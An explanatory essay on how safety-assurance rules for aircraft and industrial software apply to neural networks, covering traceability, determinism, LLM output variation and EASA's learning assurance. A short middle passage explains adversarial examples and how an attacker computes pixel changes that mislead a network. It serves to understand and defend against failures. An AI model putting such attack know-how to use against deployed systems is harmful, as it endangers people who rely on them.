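# Should AI systems be made to fit established safety-assurance rules, or should the rules change to fit AI?

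## What safety assurance requires, and where neural networks do not fit

Safety assurance is the process of using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Regulators expect it before an airliner carries passengers or an infusion pump goes on sale. The rules for it were developed for machinery, and later for software that engineers write by hand from a specification. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, fit these rules badly. Any part of a system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned component. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether learned components should meet the established rules or the rules should change to admit them.

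A landing aid for small aeroplanes shows where neural networks do not fit safety assurance. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation, and the Swiss company Daedalean studied together for a year. One neural network, together with a tracking program, finds runways in images from a forward-facing camera. Once the system has locked on to a runway, a second network extracts the runway's geometry from a crop of the image. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the estimates over time, and calculates how far the aircraft is from the glide slope, the planned line of descent. In March 2021 the team flew eighteen approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present.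 The system performed well, and the team reported that it understood the cases in which the system failed.

Suppose an assessor, the engineer who judges whether the evidence for approval is sufficient, examines the second network. For an ordinary program, the assessor would ask to see the requirement that covers a runway with its corners hidden behind trees, as in one of the published camera images, and then the lines of code that deal with it. The network has no such lines, because whatever it does about trees is spread over a great many numerical weights, none of which concerns trees in particular. The assessor would also ask whether the tests had exercised all of the program's logic. The developer could truthfully answer yes, but this would show very little, because processing a single photograph runs nearly every line of a typical network's code. The assessor would still need to know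 why eighteen good approaches, or eighteen thousand, should give confidence about the next runway in low sun. The developer could explain how written code works, but for the network has statistics instead. Balduzzi and colleagues provide plenty of those, along with an analysis of how well their images cover the positions an aircraft can take. This is serious evidence, but the rules call for a different kind.

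### The conventional path

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the report unaltered as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard terminology, in which a failure is a system's departure from its specified or expected behaviour. The cause of a failure is a fault, such as a broken sensor or a design mistake.

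Code can match its specification perfectly and still do harm, for instance if nobody thought about closed runways when writing the specification. Engineers therefore keep two checks apart. Verification establishes that the design and the code satisfy the requirements. Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones, and in safety work this means that they eliminate or reduce every hazard. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, the repeated checking of a model during its training, and the two communities regularly misunderstand each other over it.)

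How much of this work a component needs depends on its criticality level, which is set by the worst effect its failure could have. Aviation uses levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The same technology can have different levels in different uses. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed their landing aid both as help for a pilot and as part of a fully autonomous aircraft, because a wrong output matters far more when no pilot is watching. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target for critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, and they argue that testing alone cannot support such a claim, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works.

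*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a shorter paper by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), describes the conventional route to that understanding. Engineers begin with the system's environment. For a landing aid, this would include runways, weather, the aircraft's handling, the camera and the ways it can break. They write down what the system must achieve in that environment, but not how. Then they carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the required behaviour could together hurt somebody. One of the conditions that Balduzzi and colleagues examined was wrong guidance during landing with no indication that it is wrong.

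Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. These constrain the system's behaviour, set tolerable failure rates and often require defence in depth. Civil aviation, for example, has a rule that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. Validation follows and usually takes several rounds, because remedies introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system for an aircraft's electronics bay. Once engineers add it, they have to consider what happens when it fails.

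The engineers specify how the system will work only after this, and programmers then turn the specification into code. Verification checks the code against the specification, and both against the safety requirements, mainly through code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of a program without running it). Engineers often draw the whole process as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side to the code at the bottom, and tests run up the right side, with each level of testing opposite the level of design it checks. A safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, brings the results together so that other people can challenge them.

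According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods used on this route are elementary. They attribute the software-related disasters to requirements that nobody had validated properly. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor. This record is a strong argument for conventional verification, but it comes from programs that people could read. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning makes specification and verification difficult. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their own products, the steps before these become difficult as well, because the developer does not know the environment in which the model will work.

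### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs (here, the brightness of each pixel) by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers until the final numbers give the position of a runway. Engineers choose the layout of the chain, but training sets the weights. Engineers collect example images, and people mark where the runway lies on each one. A loss function L measures how far the network's answer f(x; w) for an image x is from the marked answer y, where w stands for all the weights together. Training searches for weights that make the average of L(f(x; w), y) over the examples small. The algorithm computes which slight change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes the change, and repeats the process, often millions of times. The important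 measure for safety is generalisation, the network's performance on images not used in training, which developers estimate on a separate set of examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that the data encode the requirements that developers want the model to embody. If the examples include no runway under snow, the data contain no requirement for recognising one. Engineers usually stop training before approval, which leaves a frozen model, whose weights no longer change.

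### Three principles and their purposes

The conventional path rests on three demands, the assurance principles, and a network strains each of them in a different way.

Determinism means that the same input, in the same state, always gives the same output. It makes a test result useful as evidence of how a program will behave later, and it lets engineers reliably reproduce a failure so they can repair it. Neural networks do not violate this principle as obviously as people often assume. TR 5469 observes that the models are often deterministic and that their outputs only seem probabilistic, because the environment is too complicated for anyone to foresee what the model will do in it.

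Traceable requirements have documented links to the design and code that implement them. These links show whether any requirement has been left out, and they expose code that serves no requirement and might do something unexpected in flight. A learned component loses this traceability because the choice of training data and loss function replaces the written specification, leaving no individual statements to trace. The extent of the loss depends partly on how the task is defined. An annex to TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on the road. Pedestrians include people in wheelchairs, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a complete list. The annex also describes existing standards for person detection that break the task into measurable parts, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace those parts whether or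 not the software uses machine learning.

Exhaustive verification, the remaining principle, aims to leave nothing important unexamined. Testers cannot try every input, since a grey-scale picture of one million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256 to the power of one million versions. The aim is still feasible for conventional software because its structure mirrors the structure of the problem. If the code treats every height below 200 feet in one branch, a few well-chosen tests can stand for all those heights. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, reveals any branch the testers missed. Most learned components do not mirror the structure of the problem in this way.

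Neural networks also lack separable parts. In a conventional system, engineers can usually test the remedy for one hazard on its own. If they add images of low sun to a neural network's training set, the new images may shift weights throughout the network, and its behaviour in rain may change too.

### Three responses

Changing the rules means replacing or relaxing an assurance principle so that a learned component can gain approval. Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked out one proposal before the FAA project began. It turns the V-shaped development process into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. EASA calls this kind of evidence learning assurance. The aerospace standards committees took up the same question in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviews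 whether existing aviation standards are compatible with typical machine-learning development and outlines what a new standard would need.

Restricting the system means limiting a learned component's design, size, training or use until the existing principles apply to it. A developer can freeze the model, make it small enough to prove things about its behaviour mathematically, or narrow its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, Daedalean's landing aid works only by day, in good visibility and on hard-surface runways. Such limits reduce the number of situations an assessor must consider, but they do not by themselves produce a traceable requirement.

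The remaining response, guarding, leaves the learned component unassured and adds an assured component that checks or overrides it during operation. A guard for the landing aid might be a short conventional program that compares the network's estimate of height with the altimeter and withdraws the guidance when the two differ by more than a fixed amount. Engineers can write requirements for that program, trace each one to a few lines of code, and test every branch. The old rules apply in full to the guard but no longer apply to the network, because the safety argument does not depend on the network being right. It depends on the guard detecting when the network is dangerously wrong, and on the aircraft having a safe fallback, such as climbing away for another attempt. Guarding therefore leaves the rules unchanged, but it works only as far as the guard can detect danger without relying on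 the network, and for some hazards a short program cannot do that.

Daedalean's system combines all three: narrow operating limits, a development process with new steps for learning, and a subsystem that checks whether each image resembles the conditions for which the performance figures hold.

### How standards bodies sort the technology

Standards committees have set similar limits for some time. IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, has influenced the safety standards of many industries. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarizes the standard's guidance as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This summary is broader than the entry itself, which appears in a table of software architecture techniques under the title "Artificial intelligence – fault correction"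 and so covers the use of AI to correct faults, not every use of a trained model. A developer may also still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. According to TR 5469, the established functional-safety standards do not otherwise deal with AI, apart from some that forbid it.

TR 5469 contains a finer scheme with two scales, the first of which grades the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear function with parameters set by hand. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify sufficient additional requirements and methods. Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Parts of one product can belong to different classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic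 belong in Class I, while the trained model more probably falls into Class II or III.

The other scale grades how the AI is used. It runs from level A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, down to level D, where separation and control of its behaviour keep it from affecting any safety function. At level D, the existing standards suffice for all three classes, and the model may continue learning in service. At every other level, the scheme allows training only during development. Class I can therefore include a sufficiently restricted system, Class II requires an addition to the rules, and a network behind an effective guard is at level D.

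This scheme is now moving from advice into requirements. The draft scope of the new IEC 61508, which BSI posted for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, covers Class I software directly and Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no route for Class III software, apart from a note that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware it runs on. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

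TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, and the proposal for it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the same approach as guarding. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will supply worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

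## Determinism: what the word means and whether neural networks have it

A frozen neural network, like those in Daedalean's landing aid, is a fixed calculation, yet engineers often give non-determinism as the reason neural networks do not fit the rules. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group drafting aviation standards for AI, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on self-flying aircraft, likewise attributes the difficulty of verifying neural networks partly to their "non-deterministic nature".

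Much of this disagreement is about what "deterministic" means. It can mean that the same input always gives the same output, that execution time has an upper limit, that repeating the training would produce the same model, that the model does not change after approval, or that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. A neural network can have some of these properties and lack others.

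### The same input gives the same output

Engineers usually call a system deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, which makes tests and failures repeatable. A neural network has this property once training has fixed its weights w, because the function f(x; w) has exactly one value for each image x.

It follows that the network's errors are systematic, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out. An image that produces a wrong answer today will produce the same wrong answer next year. Engineers can still speak of the network's probability of failure, but the chance lies in which inputs turn up. Pai defines the probability as

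Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

For testing, this means that running one image through a frozen network a thousand times gives no more evidence about its answers than running it once, whereas a thousand different images, drawn in the proportions the aircraft will meet, give an estimate of the sum. It also matters for design. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a No Entry sign. It examines twelve successive camera images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. The system would be very unlikely to overlook a sign if misses were independent, but successive images of one sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one image may well miss it in the others.

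However, the program on the aircraft may not compute quite the same function as the program used in training. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, compare two popular training frameworks, Keras and PyTorch. The two pad images differently at one common type of layer, so engineers cannot convert a network with that layer directly from one to the other. For the stage of putting the trained model on the aircraft, the main objective of the draft aviation standard ED-324 is that the airborne computer should reproduce the model exactly. EUROCAE's target date for publishing the standard is 31 December 2026.

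Rounding can also cause differences. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose the computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Training hardware and airborne hardware may well add in different orders. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) reports work at Airbus on a remedy called fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small, equal units. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, and they need simpler circuits.

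### Execution time has an upper limit

A glide-slope reading must be correct and arrive in time to guide the landing, so engineers calculate the program's worst-case execution time, a limit it will never exceed on a given processor. The usual kind of image network suits this calculation well because it performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. Many conventional programs are harder to bound because their running time depends on the input.

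According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the software that normally runs neural networks usually decides during execution which processor does which part of the work, and engineers can see little of how it does so. This conflicts with aviation practice, which calls for code whose memory and order of operations are settled in advance. ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, produces such code in the programming language C. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) used it on an image-recognition network and calculated an upper limit on its running time of 29 billion processor cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The analysis tool did not support the processor on which the team ran the code, so these limits apply to a different one. The team also added a margin for delays between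 cores instead of analysing them.

Twenty-nine billion cycles would take 29 seconds on a processor running at one billion cycles per second, so a network can have a limit on its running time and still be too slow to use. Graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster, but Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not consider the aviation industry ready yet to put dedicated accelerators on board. An appendix to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) examines whether GPUs could comply with the agency's guidance on airborne hardware and multi-core processors, and identifies several challenges. For now, this kind of determinism is achievable for small and medium-sized networks on ordinary processors.

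### A second training run gives the same model

Reproducible training would let an auditor confirm that the declared data and settings produced the model under review. Ordinary training is not reproducible because it starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, and the order of additions on a GPU can vary.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by training the same networks from scratch ten times. For one image classifier, accuracy averaged 93.33% on one type of GPU, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. But the ten versions disagreed about individual pictures, and accuracy varied much more within single classes than overall. Fixing the random starting weights and the shuffling did not make the versions identical, because the rounding differences remained. Removing those too increased training time by up to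 746%, depending on the network and the GPU. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents a software library that makes training identical to the last bit, even on different machines, by fixing both the rounding and the order of operations.

The assessor approves one particular set of weights, so tests of that model still apply even if its training cannot be reproduced. But if the developer trains the model again, the new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly, even with the same data and the same overall accuracy. The developer therefore cannot simply carry over the old test results.

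### The model does not change after approval

A frozen model's weights, by definition, do not change after testing. A model that keeps learning may still give one output per input at any given moment, but earlier tests do not cover its updated weights. The FAA therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic, and wants separate assurance methods for each. The question of whether developers should be allowed to update a frozen model later arises mainly with medical devices, whose regulators have dealt with it most fully.

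### A small change of input gives a small change of output

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible images, so they need each test to stand for the images close to it. For a network whose output is a number, such as a runway's position, the requirement is

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K · |δ|

where δ is the change to the image and K is some reasonably small constant. Most networks satisfy this inequality for some K, but K may be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

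Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly to make a network go wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy at Google published the best-known case in 2014. Their network correctly classified a photograph as a panda. After they changed the pixels by an amount too small to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a network only multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight, either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. Random noise of size ε on each pixel mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 10ε. An attacker can instead add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then raises the total, by 10,000ε altogether. Real networks are more complicated, but for very small changes to the input they behave much like this sum. The attacker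 can find which way to change each pixel by applying the calculation used in training to the pixels instead of the weights. Testing with random noise is very unlikely to find this combination of changes.

Conventional programs also make sudden jumps. A program that issues a warning below 200 feet treats 199 and 201 feet differently, but an engineer chose that threshold and an assessor can read where it is. Nobody chose where a neural network's jumps lie, and some lie very close to ordinary photographs. The resulting failures may be less common in flight than in deliberate attacks on picture files, because raindrops and shadows do not alter an image in the way calculated to mislead the network most, and an aircraft's camera is harder to attack than a file. But that does not give testers a reason to assume that a good result on one image applies to nearly identical ones.

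Freezing the network does not help here. Geyer and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when calculating how far rounding errors could alter the output of an 18-layer image classifier. The calculated limit grew with each layer until it was too large to be useful. Mathematicians can prove limits for some networks, mostly small ones, as the discussion of exhaustive verification explains. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, notes that it is unclear how to repair a network that fails such a check, and the developer may need to retrain it at great expense.

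### Why language models vary at temperature zero

Large language models (LLMs) seem to be a stronger case for the label, since the same question often gets different answers. Part of this variation is deliberate. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network calculates a score z for every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

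p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The setting T, called the temperature, controls how much the draw favours high scores. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, which removes the randomness. Commercial services still give varying answers at temperature zero.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the variation in outputs to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. The GPU's programs, called kernels, split up their additions differently for different batch sizes. This changes the rounding and therefore, very slightly, the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may then score highest. The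 calculation is deterministic given everybody's requests, but each user sees only their own, so the output can seem to vary at random. The paper also showed that a common explanation is mostly wrong, namely that the many parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and so change the rounding each time. The company repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

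Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Such differences spread because every new token depends on the text before it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a smaller model's answers with and without batching. Typically the first hundreds of tokens matched, but after the first difference the two answers almost never had the same token in the same position. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not prevent this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

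### Repairing the servers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand completions were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the rewritten kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

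The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and speed fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in blocks of fixed size. If the two results differ, it goes back to the last matching token. Only requests that need repeatable answers are checked this way, and more than half of requests never had to go back.

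Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep the fast kernels and control the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with the rewritten kernels. The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software versions, which is a serious limit for a cloud service but matters less for a certified installation, whose configuration is fixed anyway. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the kernels are only part of the problem, because the server's scheduler and its store of earlier calculations can also change what the kernels receive.

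### What the label hides

Engineers can therefore make neural networks deterministic in most of the senses people mean, though this usually makes them slower. The exception is sensitivity to small changes in the input. Calling this non-determinism is misleading, because a network can be wrong about a slightly altered image in exactly the same way every time. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses better terms, listing robustness, verifiability and "specifiability" among its seven main challenges, but not determinism.

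People also use the label "nondeterministic" for problems with requirements. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that a trained network fails the test of giving the same output for the same input, partly because LLMs sample their answers and partly because a network's behaviour does not follow directly from its written requirements. A developer can switch off sampling. The second reason is true, but it would be just as true of a network whose outputs never varied for the same input. Bloomfield and Rushby object to learned components because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and the inner workings are too opaque to justify confidence. Neither objection depends on randomness. A rule that demanded only repeatable outputs would admit a frozen network with all its adversarial examples, and the assessor would still have no requirement to trace.

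## Traceable requirements: machine learning under aircraft software rules

DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The FAA and EASA both accept compliance with it as grounds for approving that software. Many of its rules concern the chain of links between what an aircraft's designers asked for and what its programmers wrote. With a neural network, engineers can still record the links at the top and bottom of this chain, but not those in the middle.

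### The chain from requirement to code

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves most of the methods to the developer. At higher criticality levels, more objectives apply and someone independent of the author has to check more of the work.

The chain has four parts. A system requirement specifies what a function of the aircraft must do, and a high-level requirement specifies the software's share of that task. A low-level requirement adds enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information, and the source code implements it. For example, a system requirement might be that the aircraft warns its crew when it taxis too fast. The high-level requirement might be that the software turns on the warning within 200 milliseconds of the ground speed passing 30 knots. The low-level requirement might be to read the speed every 50 milliseconds, compare it with 30 knots and set a particular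 output, which would take a few lines of code.

Developers must record the links in both directions. Following them downwards reveals missing functions. If a high-level requirement covers a broken speed sensor but nothing below it does, somebody has overlooked it. Following the links upwards reveals unintended functions, such as a leftover routine that silences the warning during workshop tests. Some requirements legitimately have no parent because they come from a design choice rather than from the customer. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must report them to the engineers who assess the system's safety. Every requirement must also be linked to tests, and structural coverage then shows whether those tests ran all the code.

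### Where the chain breaks

Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center have studied to what extent a network can meet this standard. Their example is a hypothetical system that reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. They consider three versions, all using the same network. The first reads the signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, so a failure matters little and level D is enough. The second warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react, so it needs level C. The third steers an aircraft with no pilot and needs level B or A.

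In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wrote requirements for the whole system and derived requirements for the network from those. They chose the figures for illustration.

| Requirement for the system | Requirement for the network |
|---|---|
| Recognise a sign less than 75 metres away | Recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high |
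| Detect a sign within 500 milliseconds | Process an image within 100 milliseconds |
| Detect and read signs with at least 95% precision | Detect signs with an average precision above 95% |

Tracing works normally up to this point. A reviewer can check the conversion from 75 metres to a height in pixels against the camera's angle of view. Tracing also works at the lowest level, because the code that runs the network only multiplies and adds, and engineers can trace each operation to a written description of the arithmetic.

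Traceability breaks between the requirement to recognise a sign 10 pixels high and the weights that make the network do so. No particular weights belong to small signs or to yellow ones, so a reviewer cannot find a forgotten requirement by looking for missing weights, or surplus behaviour, such as a reaction to advertisements, by looking for weights that no requirement called for. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) conclude in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that such a model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

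They also considered treating the weights as configuration data, DO-178C's category for files that alter a program's behaviour without altering its code. Weights seem to fit this category, but the standard requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. This is practical for a short table of settings but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

### Approval at level D

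Dmitriev and colleagues propose that the developer train the network during system design, before software development starts, and then give the finished model to the programmers. This order allows the written requirements for the network to count as high-level requirements and the model itself to count as the low-level requirements. The model qualifies as low-level requirements because it specifies exactly which operations to carry out, so a programmer can write code directly from it.

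At levels A to C, reviewers would now have to trace those low-level requirements to the high-level requirements and check that they are accurate and consistent. Level D has no such objectives, but it does require developers to trace high-level requirements to system requirements, test the program against the high-level requirements in normal and abnormal conditions, and show that each high-level requirement has a test. The break in traceability therefore falls in a part that nobody inspects at level D, so regulators don't have to change anything.

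The case study gives an example of this evidence. The team generated about 1,000 images in a flight simulator, at four US airports in varied weather and light, and kept 500. It used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. It also took about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. Colleagues reviewed the training images as if they were part of the requirements. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, so a reviewer could see at once whether any requirement lacked a test. The network's average precision exceeded 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

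That result is weaker than it sounds. The requirement defines precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs actually present, which most engineers would call recall. Reporting a sign that does not exist does not lower this score, although a separate set of abnormal tests did include non-sign objects with writing on them. The network also did worse at first on the test images than on the validation images. The team studied the failures, added training images or corrected faulty labels, and repeated the cycle until the network passed. This is sensible engineering, but a test set that has guided the training no longer gives an independent estimate of performance. EASA's second report with Daedalean warns that developers must carefully control repeated use of a test set, because such reuse can invalidate claims about generalisation. None of the eleven development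 and verification objectives that the team lists for level D deals with this problem.

Level D requires little assurance because a failure would do little harm, and this reasoning applies equally to neural networks and written code. However, the reasoning assumes that the pilot keeps looking at the signs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) noted that people may trust AI systems too much. A pilot who has heard a thousand signs read out correctly may check the next one less carefully.

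### Two networks for level C

Level C includes the objectives that the level D route avoids. To meet these objectives, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues added a second network and a small conventional program that compares the two networks' outputs (*Runway Sign Classifier*). The second network has a different design, and a different person built it in another programming language and trained it on images from another flight simulator. If the networks classify the sign differently or place it in clearly different parts of the image, the program marks the output as invalid.

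The team then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly. Four more concern tests of the finished program, and for these it tested the trained model instead. It used the architecture to justify the remaining five, which include tracing low-level requirements upwards, identifying derived requirements and measuring how well the tests cover the low-level requirements. The traceability links are still missing, but the team argues that this is tolerable because the system uses two different networks. Each network then needs only level D, while the system as a whole reaches level C.

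This argument depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake at the same time, but the team measured how far their answers diverged, not how often both were wrong together. The comparison divides the area that the networks' two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the program accepts a result of 0.32 or more. Two boxes of equal size can therefore pass when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A safety argument would instead base the threshold on how far apart the boxes can be before the aircraft brakes for the wrong sign.

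Regulators may not accept the reduction to level D either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares FAA and EASA policies from the viewpoint of three manufacturers and reports that EASA will not at first lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Two networks that check each other make a stronger case than a network that is simply part of a larger system, but an applicant would still have to persuade EASA of the difference. For the version that steers the aircraft, at level B or A, Dmitriev and colleagues have so far left the problem to future work.

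### The precedent of 2011

The idea of using a model as low-level requirements comes from an earlier change to the rules. By 2011 many developers designed control software as diagrams and used tools to generate code from them, but the standard was written for text and hand-written code. RTCA issued supplements to DO-178C that add to or modify its objectives for particular techniques, instead of prohibiting the practice or rewriting the standard. DO-331 covers these diagrams, and two other supplements cover object-oriented programming and mathematical proof.

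DO-331 lets a diagram serve as requirements, and lets developers use simulations of it to meet most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements. In return, it adds objectives that require developers to show that the simulation cases and procedures are correct and to explain any discrepancy in the results. Dmitriev and colleagues applied these additional objectives to their test images in their level C work.

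The supplement shows that aviation can accept a new kind of evidence without weakening the standard for everyone else. But it kept traceability, so it is a weaker precedent for giving that up. An engineer can link each block in a control diagram to the requirement behind it. Running a trained network on test images resembles running a simulation, but Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore the missing links to requirements. A supplement for machine learning would need a substitute for those links.

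### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance as a replacement. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers all the planned and systematic work needed to show with adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements, generalises sufficiently and is robust.

The work follows the W-shaped process that EASA and Daedalean developed. The first V of the W goes down through data and training and up through checks on the trained model. The second goes down through putting the model on the aircraft's computer and up through checks on the result. For the sign reader, the steps would be as follows:

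1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from the system requirements, as they would for any other component.
2. They collect and label images according to those requirements, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Before training, they decide how to measure performance, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and which hardware and software to use.
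4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation images and select one.
5. They evaluate the selected model on the test images, estimate how well it will perform on new ones, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model for the airborne computer.
7. They check its running time, memory use and accuracy there, because the conversion may have changed any of them.
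8. They go back over the data and the training, independently, to confirm that the images matched the requirements and that nobody misused them along the way.
9. They verify that the complete system meets its requirements.

The first and last steps belong to conventional system development. The steps between them would have caught the repeated use of test images in the sign reader, since the developer uses the test set only after choosing a model.

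### Tracing the data

Conventional developers trace requirements to code, but in learning assurance, engineers trace them to data. EASA asks the developer to define an operational design domain for the learned component alone, with a range for each operating condition. It calls the conditions in which the whole system works the operational domain, and asks the developer to trace one domain to the other. The component's domain needs more detail because it determines which data the developer must collect. For example, "daytime" may be enough for a pilot's manual, but the domain for a neural network that processes camera images must specify the sun's height and perhaps its direction.

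In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that EASA sets these objectives without specifying the tools or methods to meet them. They propose a standard table for recording the conditions and a sequence of steps for deriving the component's table from the system's. Their trial on an airborne collision-avoidance system produced a more detailed result than earlier descriptions of the same task.

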